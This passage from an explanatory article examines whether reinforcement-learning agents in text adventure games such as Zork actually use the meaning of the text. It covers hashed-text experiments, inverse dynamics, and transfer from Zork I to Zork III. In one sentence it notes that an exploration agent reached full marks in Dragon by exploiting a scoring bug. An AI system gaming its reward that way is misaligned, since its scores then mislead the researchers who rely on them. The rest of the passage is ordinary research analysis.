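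Researchers also need an agent trained from scratch on the target game for comparison. It can have as much training as the transferred agent had on the target, or as much as that agent had on both games together. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls these the weak and strong transfer settings. Farebrother and colleagues trained an agent for 50 million frames on Hero, an Atari maze game, and then for another 50 million on a version that starts at a harder level. It averaged 4,105 points, while training from scratch on the harder version gave 1,425 points after 50 million frames and 5,027 after 100 million. These averages come from five runs that differed by thousands of points, but they suggest that the source training was useful and that an equal amount of extra training on the target would have been at least as useful. The comparison with the smaller amount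 of training is the right one for studying memorisation because it shows whether anything carried over at all, while the other shows whether transfer saved time.

A transfer test needs more than one pair of games. Tyo and Lipton moved agents between three Atari games, Berzerk, Krull and River Raid, and found that transfer in one direction did not predict transfer in the other. They also tested transfer from a game to itself. They froze four of the five layers of an agent that played River Raid well and retrained only the last layer on River Raid. In principle the new layer could have relearned exactly what the old one did, but none of these agents learned to play usefully. If a method fails when source and target are the same game, its failure in a different game is no evidence that the agent had memorised the first.

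### Good scores without reading

The take-or-unlock agent succeeds through a habit that works in both games. Farebrother and colleagues suspected something similar in Freeway, where the player scores by reaching the top of the screen. A network trained without the techniques against overfitting scored 0.2 when they moved it to the version with faster traffic. After further training it scored 22.5, compared with 4.8 for a network trained from scratch. They attributed this to a tendency to go up, which requires very little knowledge of traffic but let the agent reach the rewards more often and so learn from them sooner.

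Games can also share a layout. If the iron key had been in the bedroom, an agent that went north out of habit would have found it without reading the description. Following the wall can work in every maze that a program generates. Text games written with the same tools may also share whole sentences, such as standard replies to common commands, and a memorised table will have matching rows for those.

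More general abilities can transfer too. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) describes one agent that trained on Minesweeper and then played FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, and another that did the reverse. Both transferred successfully without further training. The paper attributes this to a general ability to reason and plan, rather than to knowledge of either game's rules. In a text game, better planning could raise an agent's score on the target game even if it understood the words no better.

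The best protection is to choose a target game in which the habit and the text lead to different actions, as with the decoy key. This works only for habits the researcher has thought of.

### Poor scores despite reading

A target game may penalise behaviour that was correct in the source game. Irpan and Song argue that in a fair test, a single policy must be optimal in both the training and test games, and the agent must receive enough information to follow it. Their example is a simulated robot that has to move under different strengths of gravity but observes only the positions and speeds of its joints. The best action depends on the gravity, which a single observation does not reveal. A text game could create the same problem by booby-trapping the chest and leaving the trap out of the description. An agent could then die from opening the chest even though it had read everything correctly.

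An agent can also fail a transfer test because the new game uses words it has never seen. An agent that learned all its English from game A has seen "key" and "unlock", but never "iron" or "chest". It may have understood game A perfectly and still not know that a chest can be opened. Its failure would show only that its knowledge was narrow. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing games that share many words, but this also gives a memorising agent more repeated texts to exploit.

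Differences in reward scale can also hide what an agent knows. Suppose an agent earns 35 of the 350 points in Zork I and 0.7 of the 7 points in Zork III. The raw scores differ by 34.3 points, but the normalised scores are equal because the agent earned a tenth of the maximum in both games. Normalised scores still aren't fully comparable, since a tenth of the points may be easy to earn in one game and hard in another.

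The scale also affects how the agent plays, because a DRRN's softmax depends on the differences between Q-values. The 400-to-1 preference for "down" in Zork I's living room came from a difference of about 6. If all rewards were 50 times smaller, as Zork III's might be judging by the two games' maximum scores, retraining would shrink that difference to about 0.12, and "down" would be only 1.13 times as likely as the alternative. "Down" would still have the higher Q-value, but the agent would choose almost at random unless the researchers adjusted the scaling factor $\alpha$.

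Finally, training on the source game can make an agent less able to learn the next one, which *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls loss of plasticity. According to *AltNet* (2025), nobody has established the cause, so researchers use performance as a stand-in for plasticity. A low score after retraining could therefore mean that the agent brought nothing useful with it or that it had become slow to learn. In robot tasks, *Reset & Distill* (2024) found that remedies for plasticity loss did not fully cure negative transfer, where earlier training leaves an agent worse off than starting from scratch. Zero-shot tests avoid this ambiguity because the agent does no learning in the target game. Frozen-encoder transfer avoids part of it because the scoring network starts afresh, but a fresh network can still fail to learn from frozen layers, as happened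 in River Raid.

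## Training on text with its meaning removed

Researchers can also keep the game the same but remove the meaning from its text. They train one agent on the ordinary words and another on codes that replace them, then compare the scores. If the agent trained on codes does as well, reaching that score does not require understanding the words.

People do much worse when a game loses its meaning. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) asked forty people to play a simple video game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. The players took just under a minute on average. Another forty people, who played the same game with meaningless textures in place of the pictures, took about two minutes. A reinforcement learning agent needed about 4 million actions for either version. In a harder game, hiding everything the pictures revealed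 about objects raised the average time from 1.8 minutes to 20, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

Yao and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on text games in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*.

### From a sentence to a random vector

They started with a normal DRRN, which chooses from Jericho's list of valid actions, and replaced its two text encoders with hash encoding. This turns a text into a vector in three steps:

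1. The program splits the text into words and word fragments and looks up a number for each, so that the text becomes a list of numbers.
2. Python's built-in hash function turns the whole list into a single integer. The same list always gives the same integer, but changing one word gives an unrelated integer.
3. The integer becomes the seed of a random number generator, which draws the entries of the vector from a normal distribution.

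If $h$ is the hash function and $G$ the generator, the encoder is $\hat f(x) = G(h(x))$, and the agent's Q-values are

$$Q^{\text{hash}}_\phi(o, a) = g\big(\hat f(o),\, \hat f(a)\big).$$

The encoder $\hat f$ never changes, so only the scoring network $g$ learns.

In the paper's example from the living room in Zork I, the description of the room becomes 0x6fc and the command "move rug" becomes 0x3a04. Moving the rug produces a new observation, 0x103b. The agent can learn that 0x3a04 is a good choice after 0x6fc, but the codes contain no information about a rug or a trap door. Similar texts also don't get similar vectors, because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. With 128 entries, the cosine of the angle between two vectors is typically within about 0.09 of zero, whether the texts differ by one word or by every word.

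The agent can still learn that a command such as "take lantern" tends to earn a reward, because the command has the same vector in every room.

Yao and colleagues also trained a location-only agent, which received only the name of the current location, such as "Living Room", instead of the full observation. Its commands stayed in English, and it used ordinary, trainable text encoders.

### Scores on twelve games

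The experiment covered twelve Jericho games, leaving out those in which the normal DRRN cannot score. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps on eight parallel copies of a game, with a fixed random seed. The final scores below are averages over the last hundred episodes of training and over three runs:

| Game | Normal DRRN | Location only | Hashed | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balances | 10 | 10 | 10 | 51 |
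| Deephome | 57 | 8.5 | 58 | 300 |
| Detective | 290 | 86.3 | 290 | 360 |
| Dragon | −5.0 | −5.4 | −5.0 | 25 |
| Enchanter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Inhumane | 21.1 | 12.4 | 21.9 | 90 |
| Library | 15.7 | 12.8 | 17 | 30 |
| Ludicorp | 12.7 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 150 |
| Omniquest | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 50 |
| Pentari | 26.5 | 21.7 | 51.9 | 70 |
| Zork I | 39.4 | 29 | 35.5 | 350 |
| Zork III | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7 |
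| Average normalised score | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 1 |

The hashed agent matched the normal DRRN in six games, beat it in five and did worse only in Zork I. Most differences are small. The hashed agent's higher average comes almost entirely from Pentari, and without that game both agents average 0.20.

The Pentari result is also doubtful. In *Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games*, Tuyls, Yao and colleagues (2022) retrained the normal DRRN with a newer version of Jericho, after adding some commands that were missing from the list of valid actions. The retrained agent averaged 45.6 in Pentari, close to the hashed agent's 51.9. The safer conclusion is that hashing did little harm, rather than that it helped. The two agents also scored about the same when Yao and colleagues varied the random seed.

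If hashing does help in some games, there are two plausible reasons. First, hashed vectors stay fixed, but a normal DRRN keeps changing its encoders, so $g$ has to learn from vectors that shift during training. Second, similar texts sometimes need very different Q-values. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a player about to enter the dark underground of Zork I. Adding a lantern to the inventory changes only a few words of the observation, but it determines whether the player can explore or is likely to die. A trained encoder may give the two texts nearly the same vector, whereas hashing gives them unrelated ones.

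Fixed vectors can still carry meaning. Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning* that agents with frozen language-model encoders learned faster and scored higher than a hashed agent.

### Why a location name was not enough

The location-only agent averaged less than half the hashed agent's score, even though it could still read its commands and the hashed agent could read nothing. It did worse because it could not tell apart different situations in the same place. For example, the living room has the same name before and after the rug moves or the player takes the lantern. The hashed agent could tell such situations apart because hashing keeps every difference between descriptions, even though it removes their meaning.

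Suppose a command in some room is worth 20 points on half of the agent's visits and nothing on the rest, depending on a detail in the description. An agent that receives the full description, in words or in code, can learn both values. An agent that receives only the room's name has to use one value for all visits, and 10 minimises its average squared error. If another command is always worth 12, this agent will choose it even on visits when the first is worth 20.

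The list of valid actions partly makes up for this, as it did with the locked chest, but it does not help when the same commands are available in two situations and have different consequences in each.

The best scores in single episodes support this explanation. The location-only agent's best scores averaged 0.35 of the maximum, not far below the normal DRRN's 0.38. In Detective it once reached about 350 of the 360 points, slightly more than the normal DRRN ever did, but its final average was only 86.3, so it could find good routes but not repeat them reliably. Detective alone accounts for about half of the gap between the two agents' average final scores. In Deephome the location-only agent did not find the good routes, and its best score was 27, compared with 66 for the normal DRRN.

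### Adding a code for the state

Even the full observation can leave out information the player needs, such as where she left the lantern. Gu and colleagues gave a DRRN this kind of information in hashed form.

Their agent first works out where it is by trying each direction, noting the name of the room it reaches and restoring the game to its earlier state. The names of the neighbouring rooms help it distinguish places that share a name, such as the many rooms in Zork I called "Maze". The agent also keeps the latest description of every location it has visited, which can mention the lantern it left behind. It hashes both kinds of information and passes the resulting vectors to the scoring network, along with the vectors from its ordinary text encoders.

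This agent averaged 0.36 on six games that seemed likely to require information from earlier observations, compared with 0.28 for the normal DRRN. In Zork I, it scored 51.2 against the normal DRRN's 39.4. KG-A2C, which stores facts in a graph, averaged 0.27 on the six games. An agent that retrieves relevant earlier observations and treats the choice of action as a reading-comprehension problem averaged 0.41, though much of its lead came from Zork III.

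The added hash does not explain the whole improvement, because the new agent also had an attention mechanism, which relates the words of a command to those of an observation. It was also trained on an extra task, inverse dynamics, in which it predicts the command that led from one observation to the next. Removing either addition lowered its score in Zork I. About half of the gain in the average came from Pentari, where the new agent's 44.4 points are no better than the 45.6 that Tuyls and colleagues got from a normal DRRN with added commands.

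### Removing the text encoders

Gu and colleagues then removed all the text encoders from their agent and left it to rely on hashes. Its average fell from 0.36 to 0.21. The table below sets the scores beside the average number of steps between rewards, which Hausknecht and colleagues calculated from each game's walkthrough:

| Game | Steps per reward | With text encoders | Without | Share of score kept |
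|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 2 | 288.8 | 281.3 | 97% |
| Ludicorp | 4 | 16.7 | 10.15 | 61% |
| Pentari | 5 | 44.4 | 20.3 | 46% |
| Zork I | 9 | 51.2 | 4.13 | 8% |
| Inhumane | 14 | 25.7 | 1.9 | 7% |
| Zork III | 39 | 1.33 | 0.85 | 64% |

The score on Detective barely changed, and it is high enough to raise the average from 0.10 to 0.27. Hausknecht and colleagues call Detective one of the easiest games in Jericho. Its walkthrough has only 51 steps, compared with 400 for Zork I, and a program that picked stock commands at random scored 113.7 points.

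Across five of the six games, the agent kept a smaller share of its score when the rewards were further apart. This makes sense if the agent has to learn about each state separately. The value of a reward nine steps away then has to spread back through nine states, which happens only if the agent returns to those exact states often enough. Zork III does not fit the pattern, but both of its scores are so low that the percentage means little.

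The agent's codes for the state were only approximate, so they might have been the problem. Gu and colleagues tested this by giving the agent Jericho's own code for the true state, which is unique to each state. This version averaged 0.37 with text encoders and 0.22 without them, and removing them cut its Zork I score from 53.6 to 6.25. Identifying the state perfectly therefore did not make up for the loss of the text encoders.

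### Why one hashed agent failed and another did not

The hashed agent that Yao and colleagues trained also had no text encoders, yet it scored 35.5 in Zork I. Gu and colleagues explain the difference by the way it divides up its input. The formula for $Q^{\text{hash}}$ treats the observation as one text, but the agent hashes the game's latest reply, the inventory and the location description separately. If $r$, $i$ and $l$ are these three texts, the input to the scoring network is

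$$\big[\hat f(r),\ \hat f(i),\ \hat f(l),\ \hat f(a)\big].$$

Two states with the same inventory therefore share part of their input, even if they have nothing else in common. A single code for the whole state removes this overlap. For example, two states that differ only in whether a window is open or ajar get unrelated codes.

Suppose the agent has learned, while carrying nothing, that going west through the open kitchen window in Zork I earns 10 points, and it later returns carrying a leaflet. With separate hashes, the inventory vector is new but the location vector is familiar, so $g$ can carry over some of what it learned. The agent would have to learn about the window again if the whole state had a single hash.

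If a game has 20 location descriptions and 50 inventories that can occur in any combination, an agent with one code per combination has to handle 1,000 unrelated vectors. An agent that hashes locations and inventories separately handles only 70, and each of them appears many times. The original hashed agent therefore generalised better than a table with one row for every complete observation, although it could not use the meaning of any word.

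Gu and colleagues take the drop in scores as confirmation that meaning matters when a game has very many observations and actions, because a text encoder can give similar values to similar states. But their explanation also suggests that much of the drop came from losing the shared parts. On the same six games, the original hashed agent averaged 0.34, much closer to the full agent's 0.36 than to the 0.22 of the agent with only a code for the true state. In Zork I, separate hashing recovers roughly 30 of the 47 points lost.

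This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different agents and the original hashed agent's average depends heavily on its high score in Pentari. A fairer test would replace only the new agent's text encoders with separate hashes. Even then, a drop in score might not be due to lost meaning, because hashing also hides whether two sentences share words.

### Not needed, but possibly used

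Yao and colleagues showed that an agent can reach the normal DRRN's average score on these games without using meaning, given the same training and list of valid actions. The normal DRRN's score is therefore not evidence that it understands what it reads.

The normal DRRN may still have used meaning, as the reader did in the made-up game with the brass key while scoring no more than the hashed table. Yao and colleagues compared the agents' internal representations by plotting their vectors for observations along the walkthrough of Zork I. They used t-SNE, which arranges vectors on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. The hashed agent's vectors for the living room were scattered at random, but the normal DRRN's were not, so it had kept some of the similarity between these texts, though shared wording rather than meaning could explain this. The normal DRRN also separated observations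 from late in the game, which it had never reached, from those it knew well, even when they described similar things. This suggests that its encoders had adapted to the part of the game it had played, but a two-dimensional plot cannot show everything the vectors contain.

The experiment also leaves open whether meaning would help at higher scores. The hashed agent earned only a quarter of the available points on average. Tuyls and colleagues later averaged 56% on the same twelve games with an agent that returns to promising positions and explores from there. That average includes full marks for Dragon, where the agent exploited a scoring bug, and falls to about 52% without it. In Zork I, their agent scored 103 points, nearly three times the hashed agent's score. It did better largely because it explored better, so its scores are not evidence that meaning helped, but they do show how far the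 hashed agent was from the limit of what agents can learn in these games.

Whether meaning helps can depend on the learning method. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) removed meaning in a similar way in MiniGrid and MiniHack, two collections of small simulated worlds. Agents earned extra rewards for reaching situations described by messages such as "go to the red door". They still did well when each message was replaced with an arbitrary identifier, because the identifiers still marked events worth reaching. The method that sets messages as goals for the agent did 32 per cent better with real messages than with identifiers, while the method that rewards the agent for messages that are new to it showed no significant difference.

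Removing the meaning from a game's text can hurt an agent built on a language model more, because the model has learned a lot about words before the agent starts to play. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes code to predict how an environment works. The system performed worse when less informative labels replaced the names of environments and objects.

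Jericho also provides direct evidence that such knowledge can raise scores. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) started with an agent that plans by predicting the results of possible commands, and added a language model that rates the commands on the list of valid actions. It gave these ratings the same weight as the agent's own preferences at the start of each search. The combined agent reached higher final scores than the planning agent alone in Detective and Zork I, and learned faster in Acorncourt and Omniquest. A language model's knowledge can therefore help even when the agent has the list of valid actions. However, some of that knowledge may be about Zork I itself, since the game and its solutions have been public for decades.

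## The test from Zork I to Zork III

The hashed agent's scores show that a DRRN can do well in its training game without using the meaning of the text. Training on real words might still teach an agent something that helps in another game. Yao and colleagues tested this in the same paper by moving agents from Zork I to Zork III, which they consider the two most similar games in Jericho. They froze the text encoders trained on Zork I and retrained the scoring network on Zork III for 10,000 steps, a tenth of the training in their main experiment.

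This was frozen-encoder transfer and not a zero-shot test, because the agents learned from Zork III's rewards as they played it.

Yao and colleagues moved the normal DRRN, the hashed agent and a new agent from Zork I to Zork III. The new agent is a DRRN with an extra task called inverse dynamics, and they designed it to keep more of the text's meaning in its encoders.

### Working out the command from its result

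Besides learning Q-values, the agent is trained on an inverse-dynamics task, in which it has to work out which command led from one observation to the next. Microsoft Research gives the example of a player who stands at the foot of a tall tree and then sits on a large branch. The command was probably "climb tree". To infer this, the encoder has to record where the player was both times, even if the climb earns no points.

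The agent joins the vectors of the two observations, $f_o(o)$ and $f_o(o')$, and passes them through a small network, $g_{\text{inv}}$. A decoder then turns the result back into words, one at a time. The inverse-dynamics loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = -\log p_d\big(a \mid g_{\text{inv}}(f_o(o), f_o(o'))\big),$$

where $p_d$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the command the agent really entered. Suppose the decoder gives "climb" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "tree" a probability of 0.2. The whole command has a probability of 0.1, and the loss is $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.3. If the decoder had given the command a probability of 0.95, the loss would have been only 0.05.

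The decoder must also recover each command from the command's own vector, which gives a second loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}} = -\log p_d\big(a \mid f_a(a)\big).$$

Using a decoder to turn the vectors back into words prevents the encoders from reducing the loss to zero by giving every text the same vector. Predicting the command's vector without a decoder would have been simpler, but would have allowed this.

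The agent minimises the sum of these losses and the usual temporal-difference loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}},$$

with both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, set to 1.

The agent also receives $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ as a bonus on top of the game's points. The bonus is larger when the agent fails to work out the command, which encourages it to explore parts of the game that it does not yet predict well. Yao and colleagues adapted this idea from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017). The agent in that paper also learns its vectors through inverse dynamics, but it earns the bonus for failing to predict the result of its action, rather than for failing to work out the action from its result.

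In Zork I, the inverse-dynamics agent had a final average of 43.1 points, compared with 39.4 for the normal DRRN and 35.5 for the hashed agent. The difference was bigger in the best single episodes. The inverse-dynamics agent's best scores in its three runs were 54, 94 and 113 points, an average of 87, while no run of any other agent got above 55. According to Microsoft Research, only this agent found its way through "a maze of twisty little passages, all alike". It took a coin there for 10 points, and went up from the Cyclops Room at the maze's exit to the Treasure Room for another 25.

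Inverse dynamics helped little in most other games. Over the twelve games, the inverse-dynamics agent averaged 23 per cent of the maximum score, compared with 21 for the normal DRRN and 25 for the hashed agent. Its higher final average in Zork I may not be reliable either. When Tuyls and colleagues retrained both agents, the inverse-dynamics agent scored higher than the normal DRRN in the deterministic version of Zork I (44.1 to 40.3) but lower in the stochastic version (36.9 to 41.3).

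### The scores in Zork III

Yao and colleagues report these approximate scores, out of a maximum of 7:

| Agent | Steps of training on Zork III | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics, encoders from Zork I | 10,000 | about 1 |
| Hashed | 10,000 | about 0.3 |
| Normal DRRN, encoders from Zork I | 10,000 | below 0.3 |
| Best agent trained from scratch | 100,000 | about 0.4 |

Yao and colleagues treat the hashed agent's transfer as training from scratch, which implies that the scoring network also started afresh. So its score of 0.3 shows what an agent can reach in 10,000 steps without help from Zork I. Ten times as much training raised the score only to 0.4. The inverse-dynamics agent therefore seems to have gained more from Zork I than a saving in training time. Yao and colleagues see great promise in using language understanding from one game to play another better.

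The normal DRRN also learned its encoders from the English text of Zork I, but they performed worse than random vectors. Training on real words was therefore not enough to produce encoders that transfer.

### Why learned encoders can be worse than random vectors

Yao and colleagues suggest that the normal DRRN's encoders had overfitted to the temporal-difference loss. Suppose that statues never affect the score in the part of Zork I that the agent plays. Two descriptions that differ only in whether the room contains a statue will have the same Q-values, so the encoder can give them almost the same vector without increasing the loss. If a statue in Zork III marks the way to earning a point, the new scoring network will receive almost the same input whether the statue is there or not.

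If the two vectors were identical, retraining could not separate them, because the encoder is frozen. If they were merely close, the scoring network could learn to tell them apart, but 10,000 steps might not be enough. Hashing gives the two descriptions nearly perpendicular vectors, so the scoring network can easily give them different values. The network has to learn about each text separately, but this is a small disadvantage in the opening rooms of a game, where the agent sees the same few texts repeatedly.

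Inverse dynamics discourages this kind of overfitting. The encoder has to keep any information that reveals the player's last command, such as a change of room or a new object in the inventory, whether or not it affected the score in Zork I. That information is likely to be useful in other text games too.

Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation. One check would be to freeze the normal DRRN's encoders and train a new scoring network on Zork I itself. If the new network did badly even there, frozen encoders might simply be hard to learn from, as Tyo and Lipton found with River Raid. The low score in Zork III would then be weak evidence of overfitting to Zork I.

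### Plots of seen and unseen states

The t-SNE plots of the Zork I walkthrough also include the inverse-dynamics agent. Yao and colleagues plotted the first 30 states (scores from 0 to 45) and the last 170 (scores from 157 to 350). All the agents were familiar with the early states, but none had reached the late ones. The normal DRRN's vectors for the two groups were separate, but the inverse-dynamics agent's were mixed, with similar situations close together whether or not the agent had seen them. Yao and colleagues suggest that this agent can extend what it has learned to new states, which may explain its better scores in Zork I.

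All of these states come from Zork I, so the plots cannot show how the encoders represent Zork III. They are also only a rough guide to Zork I, because t-SNE can distort larger distances. A wide gap in a plot may not mean the original vectors are far apart.

Yao and colleagues left out the 150 states in the middle of the walkthrough because some agents might have seen them and others not. This made the comparison of seen and unseen states cleaner, but it removed the states most likely to fill the gap in the normal DRRN's plot. The omission does not explain why the inverse-dynamics agent had no such gap. However, that agent had explored further, so it may already have visited some of the rooms that appear late in the walkthrough, with different objects in them or a different inventory. Some of the text in its unseen states would then have been familiar.

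Shared wording could also explain why similar situations are close together, as it could for the normal DRRN's living-room states. A better test would pair descriptions that mean the same thing in different words, and also pair descriptions that share nearly all their words but differ in something important, such as whether the player has a lantern. Researchers could then compare distances between the original vectors instead of judging a plot by eye.

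### What one point means in Zork III

The inverse-dynamics agent scored about 0.7 points more than the hashed agent, or 10 per cent of the maximum. An average of 1 could mean that the agent earned one point in every episode, or four points in a quarter of them and nothing in the rest. Yao and colleagues do not say which, or how many runs they used for the transfer test. The number of runs matters because the best scores of the three inverse-dynamics runs in Zork I ranged from 54 to 113, so one run's encoders may have learned from much more of the game than another's.

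According to the player hints in UHS's *Zork III*, the game also awards points for where the player has been rather than for what they have done. *Zork III (1982)* (2023), a blog post about playing the game, adds that a player can have all 7 points without finishing the game. An agent could therefore gain a point by wandering into the right place, without solving a puzzle or knowing why the place matters.

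A shallow habit could therefore explain the gain. Commands such as "south" and "west" appear in both games. If the encoders from Zork I separate directions from other commands, the new scoring network could quickly learn that moving tends to lead to reward. The agent would have carried over some knowledge of words, since hashing gives "south" and "west" unrelated vectors, but it would not need to understand any of the descriptions.

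The result also comes from one pair of games, tested in one direction. The two games share a setting and some objects, but they differ in size and in how often they reward the player. *Zork Zero [Infocom >RESTART]* reports 110 mapped rooms in Zork I and only 59 in Zork III, and rewards are about four times as far apart in Zork III's walkthrough as in Zork I's. Encoders that help with this pair may not help with another, so testing several pairs would have been more convincing.

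### Higher scores from training on Zork III directly

Other agents have done much better in Zork III with no training on Zork I. *Interactive Fiction Game Playing as Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension with Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the agent MPRC-DQN. It treats the observation as a passage of text, and it treats a command template, such as "pick up ___", as a question about the passage. The possible answers are the objects mentioned in the text. The agent also retrieves up to two earlier observations that share an object with the current one.

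After 100,000 steps on Zork III, MPRC-DQN averaged 3.63 points, and a version without the earlier observations, RC-DQN, averaged 2.83. Gu and colleagues later reran MPRC-DQN on a newer version of the game and got an average of 3.0, with a best score of 5. (Tuyls and colleagues list the same two figures under the name RC-DQN, so it is unclear which version produced them.)

MPRC-DQN's score shows that 0.4 was a weak baseline, and that an agent can score well above 1 in Zork III without having played Zork I. It doesn't show that the encoders from Zork I were useless, because MPRC-DQN had ten times as much training on Zork III as the transferred agents and started with word vectors trained on ordinary text. To measure what the encoders contributed, we need to compare the same agent with and without them.

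Part of MPRC-DQN's advantage may have nothing to do with reading. Yao and colleagues' agents choose commands with a softmax, which favours the best command only weakly when rewards are as small as those in Zork III. Suppose that one of eleven commands has a Q-value of 1 and the other ten have a Q-value of 0. With $\alpha$ at 1, the softmax chooses the best command with probability

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + 10e^0} \approx 0.21.$$

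By the end of training, MPRC-DQN instead picks a random command 5 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value, however small the difference in value. It would therefore choose the best of these eleven commands about 95 per cent of the time.

The scores of the agents trained from scratch fit this explanation. The normal DRRN could find points in Zork III but did not collect them reliably. Its best single episodes averaged 4.5 points, but its final average was only 0.4.

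### Could better exploration explain the gain?

The inverse-dynamics agent's bonus encourages exploration, and Zork III awards points for reaching places. If the bonus stayed on while the agent trained on Zork III, it might explain the higher score even if the encoders contributed nothing.

Yao and colleagues don't say in the paper whether the bonus stayed on during the transfer test, only that they fixed the encoders and retrained the Q-network. The instructions published with their code don't settle the question either, because they include a command for training each of the three agents but none for the transfer test. The training command for the inverse-dynamics agent sets three weights to 1, apparently for the two extra losses and the bonus.

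The bonus could easily have outweighed the points in Zork III. In the "climb tree" example, it was 2.3, more than twice the value of a single point. A decoder trained on Zork I would also probably do badly at first on unfamiliar text, which would make the bonus larger in new places.

There is good evidence, however, that the bonus alone was not enough. Yao and colleagues also trained the inverse-dynamics agent with the bonus on Zork III from scratch for 100,000 steps. It averaged 0.4, the same as the normal DRRN and the hashed agent, and its best episodes were no better than theirs. Tuyls and colleagues got 0.5 for inverse dynamics and 0.3 for the normal DRRN, both still far from 1. If the bonus did produce the gain in the transfer test, it must have worked in combination with the encoders from Zork I, or through some effect that is present after 10,000 steps but gone by 100,000.

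Yao and colleagues could have ruled out most of this with two more 10,000-step runs on Zork III, one using the Zork I encoders with the bonus switched off and the other training the inverse-dynamics agent from scratch with the bonus on.

Exploration may also have helped earlier, during training on Zork I. The inverse-dynamics agent reached more of that game, so its encoders learned from a wider range of descriptions and commands. A normal DRRN trained on the same text might also have learned better encoders, even without the inverse-dynamics losses.

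The agent may not have reached those places through better understanding, either. The maze's rooms have nearly identical descriptions, so the decoder would keep failing to work out from the text whether the player had just gone north or east, and the agent would keep earning a bonus for moving around. This could be why it was the only agent to get through the maze.

Researchers could separate the two effects by training one agent on Zork I with the inverse-dynamics losses but no bonus, and training a normal DRRN on the experience that the original inverse-dynamics agent collected. If only the first agent's encoders transferred well, the likely cause would be the losses, and if only the second agent's did, it would be the wider range of text.

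Tuyls and colleagues tested an agent on Zork III that returns to promising positions before it explores. It averaged 4.2 points with some commands added to the list of valid actions. A version that chose random valid commands after returning still averaged 3.8, nearly four times the transferred agent's score. It achieved this through a better way of returning to good positions, without any knowledge from another game.

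### What a zero-shot version would require

In a zero-shot version, the agent would keep its scoring network from Zork I and play Zork III with no further training. This would remove the doubt about the bonus, which affects an agent only through learning. The Q-values would also keep the larger scale of Zork I's points, so the softmax would favour the highest-valued actions more strongly. The researchers would need to set $\alpha$ beforehand, since tuning it on Zork III would be a form of training.

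They would need scores from a random agent and from a hashed agent that also kept its scoring network. The opening of Zork III shows why the hashed agent matters. It includes the sentence "Your old friend, the brass lantern, is at your feet". An agent that learned the value of "take lantern" in Zork I might pick the lantern up at once, which would look like understanding. But a hashed agent would probably do the same if the list worded the command the same way.

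Zork III has only 7 points available, so the researchers should also record what the agent does. Like Zork I, the game has dark areas where the player needs a light. If the agent turned on its lantern when the game described darkness in words that never occur in Zork I, and left it off in lit rooms, that would be better evidence of understanding than an extra point. For this test to work, the lists of valid actions would have to include the command to turn on the lantern in both dark and lit rooms.

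No published study appears to have run a zero-shot test between Zork games. This is not surprising, since *An Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Text-based Games* (2022) found that researchers had evaluated most methods only in limited settings. Several later experiments come close:

- Gontier and colleagues trained one model on trajectories from five games set in the Zork universe, such as Enchanter and Sorcerer. They trained it on all five games together, so it had no new Zork game to face.
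- *STARLING* (2024) describes an agent that trained on other games before playing a simplified Zork I, in which the goal was to kill the troll. The earlier training raised its scores in the first few episodes, but the agent also trained on Zork I itself for 100 episodes.
- Xiong and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of their four Jericho games, including Zork I.

*CAST* (2026) uses the zero-shot design, but with other environments. It trains language-model agents on three games, then tests them without further training on household tasks and shopping in a simulated online store.

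## Transfer between other games written by people

Yao and colleagues moved agents from Zork I to Zork III, a game in the same series, and trained them on the second game. Two earlier studies tested agents on games outside any series, sometimes with no training on the new game. The agents did badly without that training and could do very well with it, but much of the improvement came from kinds of help other than having played an earlier game.

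### Five games to learn from and a sixth to play

Zelinka trained an agent on five of his six games and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each game had been left out. The order of the choices changed at random at every step, so the agent couldn't learn that, say, the second option was usually good. The games have no scores of their own, so people assigned points to each ending by hand, and every step before the ending slightly reduced the player's score.

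Unlike a DRRN, the agent uses the same word vectors and text-reading layer for both descriptions and choices. Zelinka hoped this would help it transfer knowledge between games.

The table gives the average final rewards. "Words shared" is the percentage of a game's vocabulary that also occurs in at least one of the other five.

| Game | Words shared | Random choice | Zero-shot | This game only | Other five, then this one | All six together |
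|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving John | 68.4% | −8.6 | −11.2 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Machine of Death | 56.0% | −10.8 | −15.1 | 15.4 | 8.7 | 21.0 |
| Cat Simulator 2016 | 79.4% | −0.6 | 5.7 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Star Court | 33.7% | −11.6 | −13.2 | −2.2 | −13.3 | −8.2 |
| The Red Hair | 92.3% | −11.4 | −10.0 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Transit | 72.7% | −10.1 | −10.2 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |

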